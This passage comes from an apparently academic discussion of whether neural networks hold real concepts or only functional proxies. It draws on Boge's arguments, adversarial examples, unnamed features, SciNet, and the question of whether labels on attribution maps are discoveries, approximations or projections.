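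Boge doubts that networks have such connections and thinks they have functional concept proxies instead. A functional concept proxy is something in a network that plays the same causal role as a concept in one set of tasks but not in others. "Proxy" is meant in the everyday sense, as when a person who votes for you at a company meeting takes over your role there but not elsewhere.

The tree channels are good candidates for a concept of trees, because they do what that concept would do for someone drawing a landscape. Boge argues that such channels are only proxies for concepts, and points to other channels that Bau and colleagues found in their image generators. These produced greyish-violet smudges or vertical bars, and switching them off improved the pictures. People would never learn to associate a bed with a violet smudge. Boge argues that a network that does has probably learned which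 pixels tend to occur together, not what a bed is.

This argument is not decisive, because a smudge may be a fault in the drawing. Someone who knows what a bed is can still draw one badly. Boge's argument is stronger for classifiers that fail after changes no person would notice. In a well-known example, adding faint noise to a photograph of a panda made a network label it "gibbon", with more confidence than it had labelled the original "panda". Boge compares this to a police officer who fails to recognise a fugitive wearing a little make-up. Some experiments have found that people can predict the wrong labels a network will give to altered images, which suggests that they can sometimes make sense of its errors. Boge replies that these images are a selected subset.

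### Features that nobody has a name for

The panda photograph also raises the possibility that a network uses something real that people have no concept for. Ilyas and colleagues argued in 2019 that networks can be fooled in this way because they are sensitive to features that predict the label well, even on new images, but can be destroyed by a tiny change to the image. Freiesleben's example is a fine texture typical of sweaters, which people don't use because a sweater's shape is easier to see from a distance.

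Observers could not tell from an attribution map that a network uses a feature people have no word for. If a network recognises pandas by a faint pattern in the fur, a faithful map highlights the fur, and most people would write "black-and-white fur". They lack the correct label because nobody has ever needed a word for the pattern.

Boge calls the scientific version of this the Actually Smart Hans problem. Clever Hans, the horse that watched its trainer, relied on a cue that was useless outside the performance. An actually smart Hans would succeed because it had found something important that its audience could not grasp. For example, a network might predict experimental results from a real regularity in the data for which physicists have no concept, which would improve their predictions but not their understanding.

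In one study that Boge discusses, a network called SciNet learned to predict the position of a simulated pendulum and had to compress its information about the pendulum into three numbers. One number tracked the pendulum's damping, another tracked the spring constant in its equation, and the third was hardly active. The researchers had not given the network either quantity, but they could identify both only because they already knew what to compare the numbers with. If a number had tracked a quantity unknown to physics, they would have seen it vary without knowing why.

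Boge's examples all involve quantities that scientists already understood, so they show only that the problem could arise. The network that recognised a person's sex from photographs of the retina came fairly close to an actual case, but people already had the concepts needed to describe the differences that Delavari and colleagues confirmed, and had simply overlooked them. If the network also used something that nobody can describe, measuring a list of known features would not have revealed it.

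### Discovery, approximation or projection

Suppose an attribution map highlights the bed in a photograph, and an observer says that the network recognised the bedroom by its bed. If the network has the concept of a bed, this is a discovery about the network. In that case, the channels involved should respond to bunk beds, dark futons and a bed standing in a field, but not to a white tablecloth. They should also be useful in other tasks that involve beds.

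If the network has only a stand-in, "bed" is a useful approximation. It should predict the network's responses well on photographs like those in the training data, but fail on unusual ones in ways that make no sense to a person. If the name is a projection, the network responds to something else, perhaps any large, pale, rectangular piece of cloth. A tablecloth should then trigger the same response as a bed, and a dark futon should not trigger it at all.

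Removing the bed channel most impaired the network's recognition of places where people sleep. This rules out the most extreme form of projection, in which the name is unrelated to the network's behavior. But bedrooms and youth hostels also contain a lot of pale, rectangular cloth, so the result fits all three possibilities. The answer may also differ between channels. For example, a network could have a good stand-in for waterfalls but nothing that deserves the name "bed".

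How much this matters depends on why someone is reading the map. An engineer who wants to know whether a classifier will work in similar hotels next year can accept an approximate name, as long as somebody has checked where it stops working. A scientist who hopes to learn something about a disease needs to know what the network responds to, and the nearest familiar word may hide that. It can then be better to leave a map unnamed, as the annotators in Hamidi-Haines and colleagues' study often did.
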